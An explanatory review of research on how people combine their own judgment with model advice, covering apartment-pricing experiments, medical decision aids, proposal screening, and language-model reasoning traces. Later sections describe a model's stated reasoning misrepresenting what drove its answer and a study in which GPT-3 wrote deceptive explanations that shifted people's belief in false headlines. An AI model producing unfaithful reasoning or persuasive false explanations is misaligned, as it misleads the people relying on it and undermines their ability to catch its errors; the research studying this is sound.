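In Experiment 1, people without a model were off by $331,000 on average for ordinary apartments, and the model was off by about $180,000. Putting these figures into the formula gives a weight of about 0.77, higher than the averages of 0.55 to 0.64 in Experiment 3.

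The errors are probably correlated, though. The participants and the model had the same facts, which didn't include the view or the state of the kitchen. If an apartment sold for a high price because of its view, both estimates would tend to be too low. The more correlated the errors are, the less a person's own estimate adds. With these figures, the best weight on the model's estimate reaches 1 when the correlation is about 0.54. Above that, a person who must use the same weight for every apartment should copy the model.

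*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of when AI advice helps. The benefit depends largely on how much information the AI adds to what the person already has, but the person may combine the two badly. For example, they may average their own estimate with the AI's without noticing how much the two overlap, which economists call correlation neglect. A participant who has learned the apartment model's price for a bathroom could easily do this. If their own estimate already includes that price, its agreement with the model's prediction is not a second piece of evidence.

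Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for naive advice weighting in an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, so they followed them too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they didn't. This increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

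Something similar may have happened with apartment 12. People in Experiment 4 priced it at $1.27 million on average, even after a warning about its layout. Someone whose own estimate was $900,000 and who gave the model a weight of 0.6 would have answered $1.26 million. The $900,000 is an assumption, because nobody in Experiment 4 priced the apartment before seeing the prediction. But the calculation shows that someone could account for the strange layout in their own estimate and still answer far too high by averaging that estimate with the model's prediction as usual.

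### Telling people which features a model uses

To choose a different weight for each case, people need to know when they have information that the algorithm lacks. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used. This approach, which they call feature transparency, doesn't require showing how the algorithm combines the features. Knowing the features helped people judge when and how to deviate from the algorithm and lowered their prediction error by 25 percent.

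Someone who is told that a model uses bathrooms and floor area, but not the weights, knows that it doesn't account for the view. They don't learn that it adds $350,000 for a bathroom or subtracts $25,000 for a room, so they have less to read and no weights to dispute. They might still reject the model as too simple because they know what it leaves out.

The black-box groups in the apartment experiments had something close to feature transparency, since they knew how many features the model used but not its weights. In Experiments 1 and 2, these groups corrected the price of apartment 12 more than the clear groups did. This suggests that also showing people the weights can make them correct the model's errors less. The results can't show whether knowing about the features helped, because every group that saw predictions knew something about them.

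A third experiment tried to break the habit of averaging altogether. Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged participants to start from the algorithm's prediction and depart from it only because of their private information. This lowered prediction error by 34 percent. As a formula, the approach would be:

final estimate = model's prediction + adjustment for what the model doesn't know

Suppose the apartment model prices a home at $1.2 million without accounting for its view of the park. A buyer thinks the home would be worth $900,000 without the view and $1 million with it. If the buyer averages the $1 million with the model's price, giving the model's price a weight of 0.6, the result is $1.12 million. That is lower than the model's price, even though the buyer thinks the view adds value. If the buyer instead adds $100,000 for the view to the model's price, the result is $1.3 million. The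 buyer's general sense of Manhattan prices, which is probably less accurate than the model, then no longer affects the result.

This method works best when the model's only problem is that it lacks a fact. Apartment 12 is a harder case because the eight-feature model used every fact the participants had, including the number of bedrooms. It erred by adding the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. A person who adjusted only for missing features would have had no reason to change the price.

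On average, people marked down the eight-feature model's price for apartment 12 more than the two-feature model's. The opposite would be expected if listing a model's features helped people notice what was missing, because the two-feature model leaves out bedrooms. At least in this experiment, knowing that the model left out bedrooms does not seem to have been enough to make people consider them.

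### When seeing the workings helps

Weights can help people correct a mistake like the one on apartment 12 because they give information that a list of features lacks. Someone who examines them can subtract the $700,000 added for the two extra bathrooms, which leaves a far more plausible price than the average from any group with a model in Experiment 1. But the same display that makes this excellent correction possible can also lead to a poor one, such as rejecting a whole prediction because the model deducts money for rooms.

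The two corrections differ in how easy they are to check. During training, participants had seen a one-bedroom apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet sell for $849,000. The model priced apartment 12, which was slightly smaller, at $1.5 million, so that one earlier sale was enough to raise doubts about the price of the extra bathrooms. Checking whether $25,000 per room is the right weight takes many apartments and a statistical analysis, because any single sale would also differ in other features. A display could help with the first check by showing a few similar sales next to the prediction, so that people wouldn't have to remember them.

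Private information also helps people tell whether their objections to a model are right. Springer and Whittaker's participants could catch the program's mistakes because it was rating their own feelings. People pricing apartments in an unfamiliar neighborhood could notice that a weight was surprising but couldn't tell whether it was wrong.

Expertise can supply that knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee good corrections. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the model's weak spot in its weights, but they knew how a regression works, were looking for a flaw, and could compare the model with a large set of sales. The fashion company's employees knew their products, yet they accepted advice from the interpretable model less often than from the one they couldn't understand. People who know a business well have more reasons to disagree with a model, and some of those reasons will be bad.

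Employers can find out which reasons for overruling a model are good by requiring staff to record them. If real-estate agents wrote down why they changed a model's price, their firm could later compare both prices with what the apartment sold for. Corrections for too many bathrooms would probably make the price more accurate, and the firm could use them to improve the model. Changes based on objections to the weight on total rooms might make no difference to accuracy on average. If so, the firm could explain that weight to its agents or remove it from the screen.

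## Medical diagnosis and professional screening

The apartment experiments tested lay people who could see a model's weights, but doctors and other professionals rarely see them. Their software may show its accuracy, highlight part of an image, or give a written reason for its recommendation. These are all forms of transparency, but they give people different information and can have different effects.

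### Stating how accurate an aid is

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, told some participants what share of cancers a computer aid would find and told others nothing about its accuracy. They did not tell any participants how the aid worked, so the study tested a very limited disclosure.

About 640 people without medical training, recruited on the research platform Prolific, each judged 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. The aid drew red boxes around suspicious areas. Depending on the version, it marked 4, 8 or 10 of the 12 cancers, which the researchers described as 33, 67 or 83 percent accuracy. For each version, about 100 people knew the accuracy figure and about 100 did not. A control group of 44 people had no aid.

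People who knew the aid's accuracy reported cancer on healthy mammograms more often than people who did not (p = 0.002), but missed about as many cancers (p = 0.90). They also had lower sensitivity, which measures how well someone tells cancer from non-cancer, independent of how readily they report cancer (p = 0.02).

The extra false alarms came from people using the two weaker aids. The difference was 0.32 standard deviations with the 33 percent aid (p = 0.02), 0.45 with the 67 percent aid (p = 0.002), and close to zero with the 83 percent aid (p = 0.85). The effects on misses and sensitivity did not vary significantly with the aid's accuracy.

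Kunar and colleagues also compared each group with the people who had no aid. The table gives the p-values. Because they ran six comparisons for each measure, they counted only values below 0.008 as significant.

| Aid's accuracy | Participants told? | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | No | 0.13 | 0.005 (fewer) | 0.18 |
| 33% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 67% | No | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
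| 67% | Yes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 83% | No | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.002 (higher) |
| 83% | Yes | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.003 (higher) |

The researchers suggest that people who knew the aid's accuracy trusted it too much, and the Psychonomic Society's summary, *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, repeats this explanation. But too much trust should have done the most harm when the stated accuracy was highest, and the 83 percent aid showed no such effect.

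Under-reliance, which Kunar and colleagues also consider, fits the results better. Someone who hears that an aid finds only a third of cancers may stop being reassured when it draws no box. Yet a missing box was very informative, because even with the weakest aid, only four of the 145 unmarked images contained a cancer. People who ignored the aid would have behaved like people without one, and in the table, the control group did not differ significantly from those who knew they had a weak aid. This explanation is incomplete, since one might also expect people who ignored the aid to miss a different number of cancers.

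The accuracy figure was also easy to misread because it covered only the images with cancer. Every version of the aid also drew boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy mammograms, so even with the 83 percent aid, only 10 of the 58 boxes marked a cancer.

Earlier work from the same laboratory supports the idea that people rely less on an aid when they hear about its weaknesses. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that people in the experiments from *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) searched images more thoroughly when they believed an aid was less accurate. Vicente and Matute's warnings about AI error also made people more cautious, though in their task the caution helped.

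The mammography study doesn't show that the apartment result extends to medicine. Its participants were also lay people, they couldn't see how the aid worked, and the harm seems to have come from using a helpful aid too little.

### A written reason for each recommendation

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a closer parallel. The study recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. The students were choosing drugs, although the paper describes the task as diagnosis. Each read 15 cases from a bank of exam questions and divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and could change their answer.

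Half the students saw only the recommendation, while the other half also read GPT-4o's reasons for it. For a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack, for example, the explanation compared his cholesterol results with the recommended targets and gave reasons for choosing atorvastatin. The researchers also varied the form of the recommendation, showing some students a single drug and others two drugs with a probability for each, such as 70 percent and 30 percent.

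GPT-4o chose the right drug for 73.4 percent of the questions in the bank. Without help, the students scored 61.7 percent on ten similar questions. They earned more for accurate answers, whereas participants in the apartment experiments received a flat fee.

The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the recommendation.

| | AI right, no reason | AI right, with reason | AI wrong, no reason | AI wrong, with reason |
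|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Own first choice was right | 96.2% | 96.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Own first choice was wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Saw one drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Saw two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Written reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Since the AI was right in 73 percent of cases, the reasons raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. If both effects stayed at these sizes, the reasons would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than 44 percent of the time.

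A stronger pull in both directions is what the authority explanation predicts, and visible weights did not consistently produce it in the apartment experiments.

Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model's explanation can sound equally convincing for a good and a bad recommendation. In their theory, people mistake the quality of the writing for a sign that the answer is correct. They assume the writing is equally good in both cases, so the students' results alone can't confirm that part of the theory. An explanation can also contain useful facts, such as a cholesterol target, which might have helped some students when the recommendation was right.

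The students trusted the AI too much even when they saw no explanation. The researchers calculated how accurate students must have believed the AI to be from how far they changed their answers. When the AI was right, students who saw only its recommendation treated it as 83.9 percent accurate, about 11 points too high. Those who also read its reasons treated it as 88.2 percent accurate, which added about four points to the overestimate.

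Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer evidently doesn't protect people from a persuasive argument for the wrong one. The students had committed to an answer first, as participants did in Experiment 3 with the apartment model. But when the AI was wrong, reading its reasons did the most harm to students whose first choice was right. They gave the correct drug 14.4 points less than similar students who saw only the AI's recommendation.

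Students whose first choice was correct also gained only 0.6 points from the reasons when the AI was right. The AI would have to be right about 96 percent of the time for the reasons to help these students on average, compared with about 9 percent for students whose first choice was wrong. The average gain of 3.3 points therefore combines a large benefit for students who need correcting with a risk for those who don't.

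Khanna and colleagues also conclude that showing probabilities increases the harm from explanations. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw two drugs with probabilities, compared with 3.1 points among those who saw one drug. But the published standard errors imply that this difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.27). With or without explanations, students who saw two drugs also assigned a higher probability to the correct drug when the AI was wrong than students who saw one, perhaps because the AI's second choice was sometimes right.

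The researchers estimate that explaining recommendations only to less skilled doctors would be worth $2.59 billion a year worldwide, compared with $1.82 billion for explaining every recommendation. Both estimates are very uncertain because the researchers extrapolated from exam questions to 500 million diagnoses and assumed that each error costs $11,000.

### Whether expertise protects people

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study that tested lay people and primary care physicians on pictures of skin lesions. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), some participants saw only an AI's prediction, and others also saw a language model's written explanation or pictures of similar conditions.

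Written explanations increased the influence of the AI's answer on lay people, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, explanations improved accuracy by 13.4 percent, more than either of the other displays. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with an explanation and by 14.6 percent with the prediction alone. Explanations also often made people more confident, even in wrong answers.

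Physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8 percent with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7 percent with a prediction and an explanation. That difference was not statistically significant, so the explanations may not have affected accuracy. But physicians who read them became better at judging when their own answers were likely to be right. Medical knowledge may let a reader use an explanation to check an answer instead of accepting it.

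Khanna and colleagues found that explanations could hurt even skilled medical students in Wuhan who were suitably unsure of their answers. Explanations raised this group's accuracy by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when it was wrong, an average loss of about 0.7 points with an AI that is right 73 percent of the time. Less skilled, overconfident students gained 9.9 points when the AI was right and lost about 2.5 when it was wrong.

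The researchers describe this comparison as exploratory. Part of the difference arises because skilled students would have chosen the right drug more often than less skilled students without the explanation, so they had more correct answers to abandon after reading a bad one. They also had less experience than practicing physicians, which might explain why they seem to have been easier to mislead than the physicians in the skin study.

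### Heatmaps and biased predictions

Many medical systems analyze images and often explain their predictions with heatmaps, which color the areas that most influenced a prediction. Unlike a weight, a heatmap doesn't show how those areas affected the diagnosis. A doctor may see that a model responded to part of a lung and still not know why it predicted pneumonia rather than heart failure.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations would help clinicians spot a biased model. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to the magazine The Hospitalist. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers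 randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 without.

According to Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary of the trial, a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with clinicians working alone. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not prevent the drop.

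This finding is weaker than the apartment result because it shows only that explanations didn't stop a bad model from misleading clinicians, not that clinicians would have corrected the model better without them. The gain of 4.4 points doesn't show that explanations helped, because it combines the effect of the prediction with that of the explanation. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour argues that developers need better ways to tell clinicians why a model made a particular decision.

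In another study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heatmap. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent to 87.7 percent with the prediction. With the heatmap added, it was 88.5 percent, not a significant further improvement. Because the heatmap always came last, even that small rise could have come from practice.

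The image explanations in these trials seem to have had less influence than the written reasons in the other studies. A doctor has to work out what the colored area of a heatmap means, while a written reason states a conclusion, which makes it easier to use and easier to accept without checking. This comparison is tentative because no trial described here gave the same doctors both kinds of explanation for the same wrong predictions.

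### Screening early-stage innovations

Unlike doctors, people who screen proposals may have no correct answer to check against. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 submissions to a competition for projects with social benefits. The competition was run by MIT Solve, an initiative of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

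Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each submission, and others saw both the recommendation and a written reason for it. The researchers call the recommendation alone a black box, but the written reason was a separate text arguing for the recommendation, and it did not show how the model had reached its answer either.

Evaluators who had AI were 19 percent more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They made better decisions than evaluators without AI, whether or not the AI gave written reasons. The written reasons increased agreement with the AI but did not improve decisions further. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to accept a reason if it was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

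A press article, Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later version of the research with a less favorable result for written reasons. Evaluators made better decisions with a bare recommendation than when working alone, but not with a recommendation that came with a reason. The written reasons led evaluators to reject more submissions that an expert panel would have advanced, and reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which someone recognizes a bad recommendation and makes the right decision instead.

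In both versions, written reasons increase compliance without improving on the bare recommendation. The stronger claim, that the reasons cancel the benefit of having AI at all, is less certain because the versions differ on it.

The AI's reasons don't seem to have changed overall agreement much. According to the consultancy Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, evaluators agreed with the AI about 75 percent of the time in both groups that saw its recommendations. People working alone matched its decision 54 percent of the time. Most of the shift toward the AI therefore came from its recommendation, and the reasons added influence mainly in rejections.

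Okoone also reports that four experts set the standard for judging the decisions. A rejection counted as "wrong" if the panel disagreed with it, and nobody knows yet whether the rejected project would have succeeded. This matters most for unconventional ideas, on which experts may disagree or all be mistaken.

Rejecting a good proposal during initial screening can do more harm than passing a weak one, because later reviewers can still turn down the weak one but may never see the good one. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes plans to filter out the weakest applications automatically while protecting good ones from wrongful rejection. The organization says it is not yet ready to use AI-written reasons in feedback to applicants. In other work, such as fraud detection, extra caution might help.

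The evaluators behaved differently from the fashion company's employees, who accepted advice less often from a model they could understand. People can dispute an interpretable model's rule, whereas a language model can write an argument for each case that mentions only what supports its recommendation. As one remedy, Lane and colleagues propose showing reasons for accepting a proposal next to reasons for rejecting it, so that evaluators have to weigh the two.

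### Why trials of explanations disagree

Some studies find that explanations improve accuracy because the studies test people only on correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. If Khanna and colleagues had done the same, they would have reported a gain of 6.3 points from written reasons instead of 3.3, and would have missed the harm those reasons did when the advice was wrong.

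Other studies measure what people think of an explanation instead of what they do with it. Only eight (15.7 percent) of the studies covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* had a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 97 clinicians considered heatmaps trustworthy and easy to understand. Another randomly assigned 118 people who were not medical experts to three kinds of explanation. They preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. But higher trust ratings don't show that anyone will notice a wrong diagnosis, and trusting the AI more is a disadvantage when it is wrong.

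Averaging the results of many trials would not solve this problem, because the average depends on how often the AI was right in each trial. Suppose written reasons always add 6.3 points to accuracy when the AI is right and subtract 4.9 when it is wrong, as they did for the medical students. The overall effect would then be as follows.

| How often the AI is right | Overall effect of written reasons |
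|---|---|
| 95% | +5.7 points |
| 73% | +3.3 points |
| 50% | +0.7 points |
| 30% | −1.5 points |

Trials of the same explanation could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if it affected people in the same way. A useful meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, would have to separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. It would also have to group results by what people were shown (accuracy figures, heatmaps or written reasons) and by whether they had medical training.

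To measure how people respond to wrong advice, a study needs many errors. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, 15 cases would on average include fewer than one mistake. Researchers therefore often use weaker systems or add errors on purpose. This makes the harm easier to detect, but participants may become more suspicious than a doctor who sees a system make one mistake a week. Such trials could underestimate how readily doctors accept a rare wrong answer that comes with a convincing reason.

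## Language models that show their reasoning

Many language models produce a step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before answering, and some chat products show users the trace or a summary of it. Like the clear apartment model, these displays seem to reveal how a system reached its result. But the apartment model's weights were the whole calculation, and anyone could redo it.

Nobody can recompute an answer from a trace in this way. A trace is text that the model generates before the answer. It can influence the answer, but it may leave out what made the difference. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's stated reasoning can misrepresent the factors that determined its prediction. A trace is also new for every question, so a person who finds a slip in one learns about a single answer, whereas noticing that the apartment model adds $350,000 per bathroom helps them understand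 every price it produces.

Users don't always make this distinction. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three others, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this. The researchers use "explanation" to mean supporting details for an answer, whether or not these reflect how the model arrived at it.

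A reasoning trace is therefore only partly comparable to visible weights. Because it is prose, it can also persuade people, as the written reasons did with medical students and competition evaluators.

### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested how traces affect people's own problem-solving. They gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants could consult the model as often as they liked in a chat window beside the problems, but had to do so at least once per problem.

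One group saw only the model's answers. A second saw a short summary of its reasoning with the answer. The third saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers hoped this delay would get people to think for themselves first. They had predicted that both the summary and the full trace would raise scores.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
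| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

People who saw the AI's full reasoning traces solved significantly fewer problems than people who saw summaries of the traces or only answers (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Summaries made no significant difference to scores (p = 0.639), but people who saw either full traces or summaries trusted the AI more than people who saw only answers.

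The main weakness of the comparison is that the groups did not all use the same model. GPT-5 wrote the answers and the summaries. Because GPT-5 shows users only summaries of its reasoning, the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download, for the full traces. They chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have answered those better. The hidden answer was another difference between the groups. The lower scores are therefore specific to this model and procedure, and can't be attributed to the length of the traces alone. The comparison between summaries and bare answers is fairer because both groups used GPT-5.

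Both models got five of the ten problems right, so a participant who always copied the model would have scored about 5. Each mistake a participant corrected added a point, and each right answer they abandoned took one away. By this calculation, participants shown only the answers corrected about 1.2 more answers than they spoiled, compared with about 1.1 for those shown summaries and only about 0.5 for those shown full traces.

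Fernandes and colleagues do not report scores separately for the problems the model got wrong, so the lower figure could mean that participants corrected fewer errors or that they abandoned more right answers. Participants' comments are weak evidence that they corrected fewer errors. About 35 percent of the full-trace group said they used the model as their main source of answers, compared with 28 percent of the summary group, but this difference could be due to chance.

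For the same reason, the result for summaries doesn't show that they don't harm error correction. The written reasons in Khanna and colleagues' study hurt students when the AI was wrong, but they would have made almost no difference overall if the AI had been right half the time, as it was in the study of logic problems. That study is evidence about overall accuracy and trust.

People also judged their own performance poorly. All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, but their guesses were almost unrelated to their actual scores (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10). After each problem, people rated their confidence on a 100-point scale. They were only 5 to 7 points more confident when right than when wrong, and neither kind of trace widened this gap.

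### The processing-fluency account

Fernandes and colleagues attribute their results to processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Well-organized reasoning is easy to follow, and people may mistake this ease for having understood the problem or checked the answer. One participant wrote that the model "guided me step by step" and made them more confident in their choice.

The study's main statistical evidence is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. People who saw traces enjoyed the interaction more, and people who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores by more. Trust also rose, but it no longer predicted overestimation once enjoyment was taken into account.

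This evidence is weak. Enjoyment accounts for only about a fifth of the difference in overestimation between the full-trace and answer-only groups. People also rated their enjoyment at the end of the session, so feeling that they had done well may have made them enjoy it more. And the full-trace group did not estimate its own score higher than the other groups did. It overestimated by more because it solved fewer problems and didn't notice. If fluent text makes people feel more competent, its estimates should have been higher.

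When a text is easy to read, people feel they have understood it and stop checking. This effect of fluency differs from overload, where people stop checking because the text holds too much, and from authority, where the model's standing misleads them.

The drop in scores looks more like overload than an effect of authority or fluency. Only the long traces came with lower scores, and about one person in ten in that group complained that they were too long or confusing. One asked the model to "dumb it down." The groups reported about the same workload (p = 0.438), which is evidence against overload, although people may not experience skimming as work. Authority doesn't explain the drop well because trust rose by about the same amount with summaries, which did not lower scores. Fluency doesn't explain it well either, since a short summary should be easier to read than a raw trace, and the complaints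 suggest the traces were not easy to read.

Fluency could also have played a part in the apartment experiments. A person who follows the two-feature formula to $1,516,000 has understood every step, and may feel that the price makes sense without asking whether anyone would pay it. This could happen even if the person noticed the three bathrooms and wasn't impressed by the model. But the eight-feature formula was much harder to follow, and showing its weights raised estimates for apartment 12 by about as much as showing the two-feature formula's weights did.

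### When the model's answer is wrong

Kim and colleagues' main experiment separates right answers from wrong ones. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. The researchers prepared its responses in advance with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, and varied whether each included an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Every participant saw all the combinations. The explanations were paragraphs supporting the answer, not reasoning traces produced before it.

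The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The right-hand column directly measures error correction, although with only two possible answers, correcting Theta just meant disagreeing with it. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to its bare answer lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, which by itself could be chance. Adding an explanation to the sources lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. The average drop was about 7 points, and a rough calculation from the published percentages gives a p-value below 0.01. When Theta was right, explanations raised accuracy by about 9 points.

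These people had no record of a calculation to inspect, and they often knew little that they could check the explanation against. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones. That choice partly explains the low percentages in the right-hand column.

Sources helped in both cases, probably because they gave people something outside Theta's text. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway. The links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources that language models provide.

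Whether sources should replace explanations depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with an explanation alone, sources alone lowered accuracy by 4.8 points when Theta was right and raised it by 14.6 points when Theta was wrong. At those rates, sources alone would be better only if a model were wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Theta was wrong half the time, far more often than current models are on most factual questions. Showing both led to slightly higher accuracy than showing an explanation alone, whether Theta was right or wrong.

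Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to the one about Brazil, more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes about half. People answered correctly 30 percent of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17 percent when it was consistent (p = 0.002). Readers can therefore use an explanation to catch an error if the evidence is in the text and they put it together, much as a careful reader of the apartment model's weights could have done. Even with the contradictions, about 70 percent accepted the wrong answer. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to get right.

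*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reasoning traces. Participants, who could not verify the answers, were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they saw a reasoning trace or an explanation that the model wrote after answering. Only what the paper calls a dual explanation, apparently a case for the answer next to a case against it, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Lane and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for evaluators.

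### Reasons for believing false headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much false explanations change people's beliefs, whereas the wrong explanations in the experiments with Theta were a byproduct of testing ordinary responses. They asked 589 participants to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict of true or false, some with an explanation and some without, and could change their rating.

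The researchers produced the deceptive explanations by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because…" for false headlines. They kept only explanations that were relevant to the headline and not too repetitive.

A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32 (p = 0.009). For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72 (p < 0.001). People had judged each headline themselves before seeing the verdict, but this did not protect them. The study is relevant to error correction because it shows people giving up sound judgments for wrong ones. However, it measures strength of belief, and the smaller shifts might not change what people do.

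For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the stated reason, even if true, did not support the verdict than when it did (p = 0.02). Adding an explanation had raised belief by about the same amount. For true headlines, the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Some people evidently read the explanations closely enough to notice when the logic failed, which doesn't fit the idea that an explanation persuades people just by looking like one.

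People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong verdict given without an explanation, but adding a deceptive explanation did not sway them significantly more than it swayed others. If explanations worked mainly by making the AI seem authoritative, we might expect them to have a stronger effect on people who already trusted AI. People who considered themselves well informed about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02), though the researchers did not test their actual knowledge.

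Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people whose first rating was already roughly correct had much more room to move toward a false verdict than toward an honest one.

### Flawed reasoning behind a right answer

A trace can contain a mistake even when the answer is right. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to such mistakes. Each of the 68 participants checked six factual claims, each shown with a language model's answer and step-by-step rationale. Half of the rationales contained a deliberate flaw. In the published example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed rationale first places the city in California.

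The researchers also ended some rationales with a sentence expressing confidence and others with a sentence expressing doubt. People accepted 96 percent of answers after the confident sentence, 91 percent with neither, and 84 percent after the doubtful one. The rationales were otherwise the same, and the added sentence was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound. A flaw in the reasoning had an effect of similar size, lowering acceptance from 94 to 86 percent. Trust followed the same pattern in both cases.

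These findings concern trust and acceptance, not error correction. A person who rejects a correct answer because its rationale is bad has caught a real mistake but still ends up worse off.

The timing of the rationale made no significant difference. Some participants saw it with the answer, some after a short delay, and some only if they pressed a button. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large effect, so this result is weak evidence against the suggestion of showing a model's workings on request.

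How well people find such flaws depends on how the reasoning is laid out. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats with 50 participants recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning in all six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it answered correctly every time. They then planted a single error in some of the traces. A false alarm is a participant's report of an error in a trace that had none.

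| Format | Located the planted error | False alarms | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| The majority result of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A reusable template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

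Participants did best on both measures with plain steps, but slightly more of them preferred the format that began with a plan, even though they located the error much less often with it. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, although it produced the most false alarms.

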